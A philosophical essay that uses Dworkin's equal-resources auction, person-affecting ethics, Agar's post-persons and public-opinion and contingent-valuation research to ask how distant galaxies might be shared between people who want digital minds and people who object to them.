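Dworkin never applied his auction to space, but it would work roughly as follows. Suppose each of eight billion people gets 1,000 clamshells, and the auctioneer offers 20 billion distant galaxies that are all alike. If everyone spends all their clamshells on galaxies, each galaxy sells for 400 and each person can buy two and a half. Someone who wants wilderness can leave her galaxies alone, and an impartialist can fill his with happy minds.

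Dworkin wanted officials to ignore external preferences when they add up what people want. In his auction, however, bidders may spend their clamshells as they like without justifying the purchase, even on the state of places they will never see. A wilderness lover who does this has fewer clamshells left for other things.

People who want to keep distant galaxies wild and impartialists who want to use them may both get more than an equal share of distant space, because most people will want things closer to home. Suppose each group is 1% of the population and spends all its clamshells on distant galaxies. If everyone else spends 90% of their clamshells near Earth, each group gets about 8.5% of the distant galaxies. If everyone else spends 99% near Earth, each group gets about a third.

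Even so, an equal start is unlikely to lead to anything like policy C, which gives 99.99% of everything to highly efficient digital minds. If impartialists make up 1% of humanity, they could buy that share of distant space only if everyone else together spent no more than eight million clamshells on it, or about a thousandth of a clamshell each. Eight thousand committed wilderness lovers, one person in a million, would spend that much by themselves.

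Objectors could not afford to keep hedonium out of every galaxy. Even a single hedonist could bid all 1,000 of his clamshells on any galaxy, so they would have to push the price of every galaxy above 1,000. That would take more than 20 trillion clamshells, two and a half times as many as exist. If the auctioneer sold stars one at a time, the cost would be at least 50 billion times higher.

The outcome can pass the envy test even if an objector hates it, because she doesn't want to own the hedonist's galaxy. Economists have studied versions of the test for people who care about what others consume. *Fairness and externalities* (2016) examines one that goes back to the economist Duncan Foley, in which each person imagines swapping holdings with somebody else and considers whether the whole result would be better. This doesn't help the objector either, because if she swapped with the hedonist,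 the hedonium would still exist and she would own it. Tests of this kind don't capture her objection, since they check whether somebody else got a better share and she isn't complaining about hers.

### Rules that bind every buyer

Since objectors can't buy a veto, they need a rule that restricts all buyers. Dworkin discussed such rules in the third part of *What Is Equality?* (1987). Bidders can't decide what a thing is worth to them until they know what they may do with it, so the auctioneer has to settle their liberties before the bidding starts. As Iorns explains, Dworkin starts with a presumption of freedom. The auctioneer should offer resources in as abstract a form as possible, so that people can fit their purchases to their own plans. In space, this would mean selling the matter in a galaxy without conditions such as "for human settlement only".

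Dworkin rejects restrictions that rest on religious or personal morality. People may need a certain moral setting for the life they want, but they have to pay what it costs others, and nobody gets it "for nothing in advance". This excludes banning hedonium on the grounds that it is worthless, or requiring that space stay human. It would also exclude a rule that an impartialist might like, requiring owners to use every usable star.

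Dworkin does allow restrictions that correct for burdens some people impose on others, such as pollution, but these corrections must stay neutral between moral views. Someone who objects that hedonium pollutes the universe she lives in could not rely on them, since it burdens her only because of her moral views. By contrast, if the owners of Andromeda enclosed its stars to capture their light, the galaxy would fade from Earth's night sky 2.5 million years later, for hedonists and their critics alike. A rule that protected the sight of the galaxy could be neutral in the way Dworkin requires.

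Dworkin also allows restrictions that counteract prejudice. In his example, enough racists organise to buy up land for housing and keep black people out. They pay the full price and break none of the earlier rules, but he thinks a system which lets prejudice ruin lives does not treat everyone with equal concern. His "principle of independence" would put the victims as nearly as possible where they would have been without the prejudice, though he does not say exactly how. In space, the principle might protect people who wanted to continue their lives as digital minds, if a hostile majority tried to buy up everything such minds could run on. Whether it would protect digital minds that nobody has made yet depends on whether they can be victims.

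Dworkin's scheme also gives objectors more than these rules suggest, because he wants the auction to wait until all the bidders have had as much chance as they want to form and examine their convictions. Someone who thinks that humanity has barely begun to consider hedonium could therefore reasonably ask for a delay, and an impartialist would lose almost nothing by waiting even a century.

Dworkin also considers the real world, where people start with unfair shares. According to Iorns, Dworkin would let governments restrict people's present liberties, but not below the level they would have under the best fair division that is technically possible. Suppose a hedonist launches the first probes and seizes 10,000 galaxies. Under this principle, he could not complain about a rule that kept 9,900 of them wild, since he could hardly have bought 100 at a fair auction. A rule that also banned hedonium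 in the last few would go too far.

### Who loses if nobody makes digital minds

Suppose living people agree never to make digital minds and keep to the agreement. Dworkin's argument counts against this ban only if the ban denies somebody equal concern. It probably doesn't deny equal concern to the minds themselves, because governments owe that to the people they govern, and this doesn't include minds that never exist.

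It would also be impossible to show equal concern to every possible mind, because there are vastly more possible minds than the cosmos could hold. Every mind created would use resources that could have gone to another, so if each possible mind had a claim to exist, any use of the cosmos would wrong nearly all of them. Impartialists do better to argue that a cosmos full of happy minds would be more valuable, rather than that possible minds have a right to it. Shulman and Bostrom note that people who put great value on creating good lives could see a failure to populate the future with such minds as an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of the future's potential value.

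The argument looks more promising when applied to the people who wanted to make the minds. They exist, they would have had galaxies of their own, and a ban would give the objectors the moral environment they want without requiring them to give up any of their own resources. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes that Joel Feinberg came to oppose laws based on moral disapproval because they take away their victims' autonomy. That reason protects would-be creators, who have autonomy to lose, but not minds that never come into being. It applies even more strongly to people who want to become digital, because a ban would control what they may do with their own lives.

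However, this answer makes the case against a ban much weaker. The case now rests on the creators' loss of a project they care about rather than on the loss of the lives themselves, and objectors can lose a life's work too.

On some views, nobody has a complaint. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Under a strict version of this person-affecting view, people have no duty to create digital minds, however happy those minds would be, and they have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people who already exist.

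A serious drawback of the strict version, which Shulman and Bostrom point out, is that it gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. It also helps objectors less than they might hope. Decisions about space will affect who meets whom, and so which humans are born later. If digital minds crowd out humans in a million years, those particular humans would never have existed had people chosen differently, so on this view nobody now has a duty to spare them. People have duties only to those whose existence doesn't depend on the choice, which in practice means those already alive.

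A similar point applies to people who oppose digital minds for the minds' own sake. The reasoning in *Human dignity and the creation of human–nonhuman chimeras*, which discusses laboratory animals with human-like mental capacities, also applies to digital minds. If harm means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, creating a being can't harm it unless its life is not worth living, since its only alternative was never to exist. This supports a rule against creating miserable digital minds. Once created, they would have as strong a complaint as anyone, and Dworkin's allowance for burdens on others would cover it. But a happy digital mind would have no such complaint, so the argument can't justify a ban on all digital minds.

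Few people hold the strict person-affecting view, and there are several positions between it and the impartial view. One gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Another, which Shulman and Bostrom describe, denies that there is any general reason to fill the future with happy lives but requires the future as a whole to contain more good than bad. If a billion minds were going to suffer terribly, one would have to create enough happy minds to offset them. That might take a billion, or a thousand billion if suffering mattered a thousand times as much, but either number would fit in a tiny part of the cosmos. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone unsure which of these theories is right should probably set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if they think digital minds would use them better. On that reasoning, doubt about the moral standing of possible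 minds supports giving living people a generous share of the cosmos, but not a veto over how the rest is used.

The answer also changes once the first digital mind exists. Until then, a ban that rested on contempt for digital minds would insult nobody who could object. Afterwards it would insult actual members of the group, much as a law against births in a despised minority insults its living members, and Dworkin's argument would apply in its original form. Shulman and Bostrom allow that a few very limited digital minds might exist already.

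### Agar and beings with stronger claims

Nicholas Agar (2012) offers existing people a reason of their own to prevent some new minds from coming into existence. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* is mainly about humans who use biological or cybernetic technology to become "post-persons", beings with higher moral status than persons. Its argument could also apply to digital minds.

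Agar first has to show that a status above personhood is possible. Philosophers commonly treat personhood as a threshold, so everyone who can reason about what to do counts equally, even though some people reason better than others. Agar compares this to a language school that puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Differences within the intermediate class don't matter, but a large enough improvement moves a student up. Rocks, sheep and persons already have three different levels of status, and abilities could improve without limit beyond the human range, so Agar thinks there is probably at least one more level. Humans would struggle to describe it, because understanding the kind of reasoning that earns the higher status requires being capable of it.

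Agar then assumes that post-persons would always behave rightly, and argues that this would not protect ordinary people. It is wrong to kill a person in a medical experiment, however much others would benefit, yet people think it acceptable to do this to rhesus monkeys. Post-persons might be equally justified in doing it to humans. Humans would probably get little in return, since monkeys with Parkinson's disease do not get the treatments that research on monkeys produced until every human patient has had them. Ordinary people could not complain about this treatment, because it would be right, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings whose needs would come before theirs. Nobody has a duty to create such beings, so Agar concludes that people should avoid the risk.

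Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, answers that the comparison with monkeys is unfair because humans often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He thinks the right comparison is with a world where humans treat animals only in justified ways, and animals there might be no worse off than in a world without humans. Even if ordinary people lost overall, the value of the new lives might outweigh their loss. Douglas imagines a godlike observer of a world with all the present animals but no persons. Adding persons would make things worse for the animals, but it is far from obvious that the observer should not add them. He concludes that people who hesitate to say humans should never have existed have some reason to hesitate about Agar's conclusion too.

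How serious the threat is depends partly on what gives a being its status. *The perils of post-persons* observes that if status depends on a being's interests instead of a threshold such as the ability to reason, it becomes more plausible that post-persons could justifiably treat people as people now treat animals. Digital minds might have stronger claims than humans even without higher status. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish beings whose interests count for more from beings that get more well-being out of the same resources, and the second kind could be enough to leave humans with too little. In their example, if a government shares a basic income equally among humans and a fast-growing population of digital minds, each payment soon falls below what a human needs to live. If it divides the money so that everyone benefits equally, nearly all of it goes to the minds, which can live much longer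 on the same amount.

Dworkin's distinction does not remove this worry, because someone who fears that others could rightly take what she needs has a personal preference, one about what happens to herself. But that preference is a reason to want security, not to want a cosmos without digital minds. Agar allows that humans might be safe if technology produced enough to satisfy everyone's interests at once. Even millions of stars per person might not be enough, because digital minds could go on making copies until no amount was. A guaranteed share would therefore require limits on copying, or some assurance that digital minds would respect that share even when they could make far better use of it.

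Shulman and Bostrom suggest building minds that support the guarantee, and compare the human share to the protection societies give groups with expensive needs, such as disabled people and the white rhinoceros. They also ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. Parents teach their children values, but many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children to respect existing institutions. If that objection is sound, designing minds to accept the human share would be the surest way to protect it but would wrong those minds.

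### The impartialist's wish is external too

Dworkin's rule would exclude impartialists' wishes for distant galaxies as well as other people's objections to them. Suppose 90 people each want a galaxy to stay free of hedonium with a strength of 1, while ten impartialists each want hedonium there with a strength of 5. None of them will ever visit. If officials count every preference, the objectors win by 90 to 50. If officials ignore only the objectors' preferences, the impartialists win by 50 to zero. If officials follow Dworkin and ignore external preferences on both sides, the result is a tie at zero, which officials can't use to decide.

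Supporters of the generous-share compromise therefore can't consistently dismiss objections to hedonium for being external and also assign nearly all of the cosmos to impartialists because impartialists want it so much.

It doesn't help an impartialist to call his wish a moral claim, because objectors can say the same about theirs. Chang cites the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who would not let anyone defend a legal arrangement by claiming to have a better conception of the good than their fellow citizens. Under Ackerman's rule, neither side could use its moral view to justify the law. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Chang also quotes, suggested that utilitarians could leave out pains that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This would remove the objectors' distress from the count and leave the impartialist's plans untouched, but objectors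 who think utilitarianism is false have no reason to accept a count that assumes it is true.

Impartialists could also claim to speak for the future minds, whose wishes for their own lives would be personal. Once those minds exist, anyone who counts personal preferences will have to count theirs. Before then, the claim has a serious flaw, because whoever makes the minds decides what they will want. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that the universe contain at least fourteen stars. They could just as easily design minds that wanted hedonium in every galaxy, or minds that wanted every galaxy left wild. Counting the wishes of future minds in advance would let each side promise to make billions of supporters, while counting them only once the minds existed would give each side a reason to make its own supporters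 first.

Comparing future minds to the impartialist's children doesn't help either. John Harsanyi classed concern for family and friends as a personal preference, as Chang reports, but he thought that people give less weight to complete strangers, and nearly all of these minds would be strangers. If an impartialist may still count them as family, an objector may also count as family the human descendants she hopes will live among the stars.

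Objectors can also speak for future minds, and they have the better claim when those minds would be miserable, because miserable minds, once created, would be actual beings with a complaint. An impartialist who accepts that Dworkin's argument protects only actual beings has to accept this too.

The impartialist's best answer is that owners may do as they like with their own shares, as in Dworkin's auction. Nobody then has to count his preference, just as Ben needs no vote to hang a painting. The wilderness lover can use the same argument to leave her galaxies alone, so it favours neither side. However, according to First Things, bidders can buy material resources but not other people's labour. An owner who turned his matter into minds that can think and feel would therefore not own the minds or their work, and he could not treat them however he liked.

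This answer also gives impartialists only what they could have bought if everyone had started with equal resources. If other people would bid almost nothing for galaxies they will never see, impartialists could get nearly all of them. But if impartialists made up 1% of humanity, and another 3% would spend all they had to keep distant galaxies wild, impartialists would get at most a quarter.

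## What people want for distant space, and how strongly

No known survey covers distant galaxies or hedonium. The nearest evidence comes from polls about sentient AI and moon colonies, studies of what people would pay to protect wildlife they will never see, and experiments on values that people refuse to trade. Most Americans say they would ban sentient AI, which would take at least as much from an impartialist as any other common wish. But people can agree with a ban in a survey within seconds and without giving anything up. A person's veto breaks the compromise only if they care about it almost as much as about everything they would get for themselves.

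### Support for banning sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. The survey asks whether people support a global ban on developing sentience in AI, and defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest results, from 1,099 adults who closely matched the American population in age, sex, region, race, education and income. In November and December 2024, 66% supported the ban, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. The institute collected another wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), so newer figures should follow.

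The 66% includes people who only "somewhat agree" and leaves out those with no opinion. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit volunteers, only 57% supported the ban. That gap is slightly larger than the whole rise since 2021. The Prolific group was more liberal and knew AI better (64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the main sample), but those differences explained little of the gap.

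Many of the ban's supporters do not seem to despise the minds it would prevent. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 71% of respondents in 2023 thought sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported giving it legal rights. In the same year, 61.5% backed the ban in the main survey and 69.5% in a supplementary one, so many people must both back the ban and think sentient AI would deserve respect. Dworkin's argument gives reason to ignore a veto that treats digital minds as inferior, but it would not apply to many of these people's objections.

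None of these figures measures w, the weight a supporter puts on the ban. Asking people about a gamble would come closer. Suppose they had to choose between a generous share in a cosmos full of digital minds and a coin toss between their ideal future and human extinction. Under the scoring that defines when the compromise breaks, anyone with w above 4/9 would choose the coin toss. Probably far fewer than 66% would choose it, but even a small group could matter if everyone has a say. If the rest of the world resembled the United States and one in ten of the ban's supporters chose the coin toss, that would be more than 500 million people.

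Opposition to very capable AI is at least as widespread, but much of it has little to do with digital minds themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. In *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post about informal polls of a few hundred Americans each, 75% called building superintelligence a bad idea and 6% a good one. Someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence wants safety, as impartialists do, and might have no objection to happy digital minds that threatened nobody.

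### Colonies, mines and reserves

In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,105 American adults whether forming a colony on the moon was a good idea; 26% said it was, 35% called it a bad idea and 39% weren't sure. Only 19% said they would definitely or probably live there. Those who called it a bad idea may have been thinking of cost or danger rather than of keeping the moon wild, especially as 52% of the same sample favoured sending astronauts to Mars. Space colonisation in general had more support in the informal polls on LessWrong, with 37% for it, 16% against and nearly half undecided.

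People seem to support mining in some places more than others. Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues studied reactions to space mining in *Protecting the Planet or Destroying the Universe?*. Hornsey says in EHN's *Mining the heavens* that people were much more supportive of mining asteroids than of mining the ocean floor, Antarctica or the Alaskan tundra. They were less keen on mining the Moon, presumably because they think of it as pristine, as *Is mining in space socially acceptable?* (2022) suggests.

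If people mainly want to protect places they know, an impartialist can satisfy them while giving up almost nothing. A galaxy known only by its catalogue number has more in common with an asteroid than with Antarctica. But asteroid mining could provide metals for people on Earth and might spare some of Earth's wild places, while hedonium in a distant galaxy would do neither. Support for asteroid mining may therefore be weak evidence of support for hedonium.

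In the Royal Society's *Public Dialogue on Space*, which Ipsos ran in Britain, participants who had time to learn about the subject talked about protecting areas of space for conservation or research. They also suggested licensing space companies, so that authorities could enforce the law by withdrawing licences. They found lasting projects such as solar power from space easier to justify than mining, which they saw as a quick and temporary fix. Discussions like these bring out ideas that a pollster might not think to ask about, but they can't show how many people in the country would agree.

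In *Superintelligence survey*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asked readers interested in his book on AI, "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" This question comes closest to asking about the fate of the cosmic endowment. The survey received 14,866 responses, but respondents chose to take part, so they can't be taken to represent the public. A yes also wouldn't show whether a respondent wanted human life, digital life or a galaxy of pure pleasure.

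### Wanting something for oneself and for everyone

The LessWrong polls also come close to testing the difference between personal and external preferences, more or less by accident. When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the option of changing their mind, about 66% of respondents said yes and 14% said no. Support was lower on questions about whether the world would be better if everyone had some benefit. 51% favoured a world where everyone could work on whatever they liked and still live well, and 25% opposed it. For a world where everyone had ten times as much income after inflation, 39% were in favour and 19% against.

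A commenter thought the change of wording explained the difference. For example, people might like to be able to change their own appearance at will without thinking the world would be better if everyone could. If that is right, some people have external preferences against the generous shares themselves, because they would rather others did not live in such abundance. The compromise could not satisfy them by changing what happens in distant galaxies.

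Other explanations are less troubling. Several commenters suspected that people reject offers that sound too good to be true. One compared the question to a phone call offering to halve somebody's car insurance, which nearly everyone would hang up on even though they would like the saving. Others pointed to the meaning people find in work. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed, in a version of the question where magic supplied the goods and nobody lost anything. Whatever the explanation, these answers are a reason not to assume that people will welcome the compromise as long as it makes them rich.

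### Whether the wish grows with the amount at stake

In contingent valuation surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for something that no market sells. Economists use these surveys to measure existence value. The surveys also provide the best available evidence on whether people want a lot of something they will never see, or would be nearly as happy with a little.

The best-known study followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to use contingent valuation to claim damages, and hired researchers to examine the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia about waterfowl dying in waste-oil ponds in another part of the country. The shoppers stated the most their household would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds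 to protect the birds. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by a tenth. The median was $25 in all three versions.

In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that results like this arise because people are stating what they would pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and a small cause provides about as much of it as a large one. If this applies to space, many preferences that seem external would be more personal. A person who offers to pay for wild galaxies might mainly want to feel that they had done their part, and a small reserve would let them feel it.

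In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Carson (1997) defends the method. He replies that motives matter little if people would really pay for the good, and he blames flat answers mostly on bad surveys. The bird questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a shopper who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small amounts. Desvousges and colleagues had also published data without the most extreme answers, and Carson found that payments in these data did rise with the percentage. He still concedes that anyone willing to trust a quick survey in a shopping mall should probably count the study as evidence of insensitivity.

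Carson's criticism of a study of wilderness areas by Peter Diamond and colleagues is stronger. They found no significant difference between what people would pay to protect areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. Carson points out that their test ignored the order of the sizes, and that a test which used it found payments rising with acreage. In the same study, people would pay an average of $28.54 to protect one area and $78.90 to protect all 57, which had about ten times as much land. Carson also checked Kahneman's claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in lakes across Ontario than in one small region of it. On Kahneman's own graph, the amount for the whole province was about 50% higher.

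Carson adds that more than 30 tests of scale have compared independent groups, although critics had written as if their own were the only ones. These tests have not settled the dispute. The OECD notes that the economist Jerry Hausman still called the method "hopeless" in 2012, after thousands of studies.

For the generous-share compromise, how payments rise with the amount protected matters more than whether they rise at all. The bird averages fit a curve on which saving a hundred times as many birds raises payments by about 10%. The wilderness averages fit a steeper curve, on which ten times as much land is worth 2.8 times as much. Carson's analysis of the trimmed bird data gives a straight line that starts at about $47 and rises by $8.48 for every 1% of the population saved. The table shows what share of a person's wish for wild galaxies reserves of different sizes would satisfy if satisfaction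 followed each of these patterns, which nobody has tested. It assumes that reserving every galaxy would satisfy the wish completely.

| Pattern | 1% reserve | 10% reserve | 50% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through the bird averages | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Curve through the wilderness averages | 13% | 36% | 74% |
| Carson's line through the trimmed bird data | 6% | 15% | 53% |

The top and bottom rows come from the same shoppers. They differ so much because the survey asked about saving at most 2% of the bird population, and values for larger numbers are guesses. Fitting a curve to the answers gives about $95 for saving every bird, while fitting a straight line gives nearly $900.

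Under all three patterns, the compromise would hold with a reserve small enough for the impartialist to accept. If every galaxy counted equally, a wilderness lover with a weight of 0.6 on wild galaxies would score above 0.5 only if just over 23% of galaxies stayed wild. That share falls to about 19% with Carson's line and to less than 4% with the wilderness curve. With the curve through the bird averages, a single galaxy would be enough. These figures are rough, partly because income limits what people can offer to pay, so their offers may level off sooner than their desires do.

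Another experiment by Kahneman and Knetsch bears on how to measure w. They telephoned three groups of people and asked what they would pay for better equipment and staff for rescue work. The group asked only about this would pay $122.64 on average. The second group first valued disaster preparedness in general, then allocated $74.65 to rescue work. The third group valued environmental services as a whole, then disaster preparedness, then rescue work, for which it would pay $14.12. Carson considers this ordinary economics, since people who have already agreed to pay for other things have less money left and less need for more.

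Asking only about hedonium would probably inflate w in the same way. The weights in the formula must add up to one, so a fair survey would ask people to divide their concern between hedonium, wilderness, digital minds, their own lives and anything else they cared about. If the ninefold drop in the rescue figures were typical, someone who seemed to give a veto a weight of 0.6 when asked only about the veto would give it less than 0.1 when asked about everything. The veto would then strain the compromise a little but come nowhere near breaking it.

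Flat answers about birds could also mean that some people would reject the compromise. Some shoppers may have wanted to help birds and felt that saving 2,000 was a respectable amount of help. Others may have thought it wrong for oil ponds to kill any birds. They would value a programme that ended the deaths equally whether it saved 2,000 birds or 200,000, but might see almost no value in one that ended only half the deaths. In space, the first group would be content with a small reserve, while the second would probably reject any compromise that still allowed some of what they thought was wrong.

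### Values that people refuse to trade

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied this second attitude in *Protected Values* (1997). They asked people about acts such as destroying natural forests and driving species extinct, or using safe drugs to make normal children more intelligent. A person has a protected value if they reject such an act no matter how great its benefits. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values often consider a small violation as wrong as a large one. Similarly, someone with a veto on digital minds considers one galaxy of them as wrong as many.

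Protected values also tend to be about what a person does, not only what happens. Someone may refuse to take part in destroying a forest without feeling equally bound to stop everybody else. If objections to digital minds work the same way, many objections that look like vetoes are easy to satisfy. The objector needs a share of space where nobody makes such minds, and perhaps an assurance that her taxes and vote will not help make them elsewhere. She might still refuse to sign the compromise, because signing could seem like taking part.

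Baron and Sarah Leshner then tested how firm these refusals are, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They asked people to think of cases in which the benefits would be large enough to justify violating the value. Many could, and afterwards they were less likely to say that the value was absolute. People with protected values also accepted some trades when the harm was small or unlikely enough. That would make a ban in space much easier to enforce, because people who tolerate a tiny risk of violation would not need a guardian on every probe.

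However, people may react badly to the offer itself. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described sacred values as those a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. In one of their experiments, a hospital administrator could spend a million dollars to save a boy who needed a new liver, or spend it on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Tetlock calls trading a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

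Offering an objector more galaxies if she drops her veto on digital minds looks like a taboo trade-off, and it could offend her enough to make agreement harder. An impartialist would do better to explain that, in his view, a ban would prevent an enormous number of good lives. He would then be asking her to weigh one moral concern against another, as in the moral trades Ord describes, where Victoria helps the poor in return for Paul giving up meat.

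Evidence from a real conflict supports this advice. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented possible peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required the respondent's side to give up something important, such as land or the right of return. Among people who considered it sacred, adding money or other material benefits to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Their opposition softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

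People can also hold to their refusals when offered real money. In *The Price of Your Soul* (2012), Gregory Berns and colleagues let people earn up to $100 for each statement of their values that they contradicted in a signed document. People accepted money to contradict some statements but refused for others. A hundred dollars is a weak test of a sacred value, but money may be even less persuasive under the compromise, because everyone would already have nearly all they wanted for themselves. Someone who would give up a veto today for a long and comfortable life might refuse any offer once that life was guaranteed. Impartialists therefore have a reason to settle the question of vetoes before anyone hands out shares.

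Baron and Leshner's subjects yielded when prompted to think, but offering the settlers and refugees more made them angrier. This may be partly because the value was more central to the settlers' and refugees' lives. Few people today belong to a community that defines itself by opposition to digital minds, so most vetoes on them are probably still the kind that people give up when prompted to think. That could change if digital minds become the subject of a long political or religious conflict.

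### How long today's answers might last

The public is still unsure about the facts behind these questions. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% of the main sample believed sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it did not, and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 40% were unsure and 25% said no. Many people must therefore support banning something they doubt anyone could make. Opinions about AI's abilities can also change quickly. In the LessWrong polls, the proportion who thought superhuman AI would ever be possible rose from 25% to 35% in about half a year.

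Information can change what people want as well as what they expect. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who opposed legal personhood for AI learned that corporations and, in some countries, parts of nature already have it. About one in six changed their minds. The paper also mentions that an earlier Sentience Institute survey, about factory farming, failed to replicate. The AIMS figures therefore call for caution, since respondents may agree with a sweeping ban without having considered what it would involve.

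Small changes of wording have large effects even on familiar subjects. Carson cites an old American experiment in which 82% agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, but only 63% agreed that something "might" be done. In another, 92% responded favourably to a description of other people's hospital insurance, but only 66% did when asked about taking it out themselves. Support for a ban on sentient AI might fall in the same way if the question mentioned what respondents would lose, which could include much of the wealth that pays for their generous share.

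It is hard to predict how opinion will change as people learn more. The Prolific volunteers knew more about AI than the main sample and supported the ban less, which suggests that familiarity weakens opposition. Yet the main sample's support for the ban rose from 2021 to 2024, while AI was becoming far more familiar. Meeting digital minds might lead some people to drop a veto if the minds seemed happy, or to adopt one if they seemed to suffer.

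A better survey would give people time to learn and argue before they answered, as the Royal Society's participants had. It would describe hedonium, wild galaxies and digital minds together, say what each ban or reserve would take from other people, and ask how much half of what they wanted would be worth to them. If someone says half would be worth about half as much as the whole, a reserve can partly satisfy their wish. If they say it would be worth nothing, the survey would then ask whether they would really risk humanity's future on a coin toss for a chance at everything they wanted.
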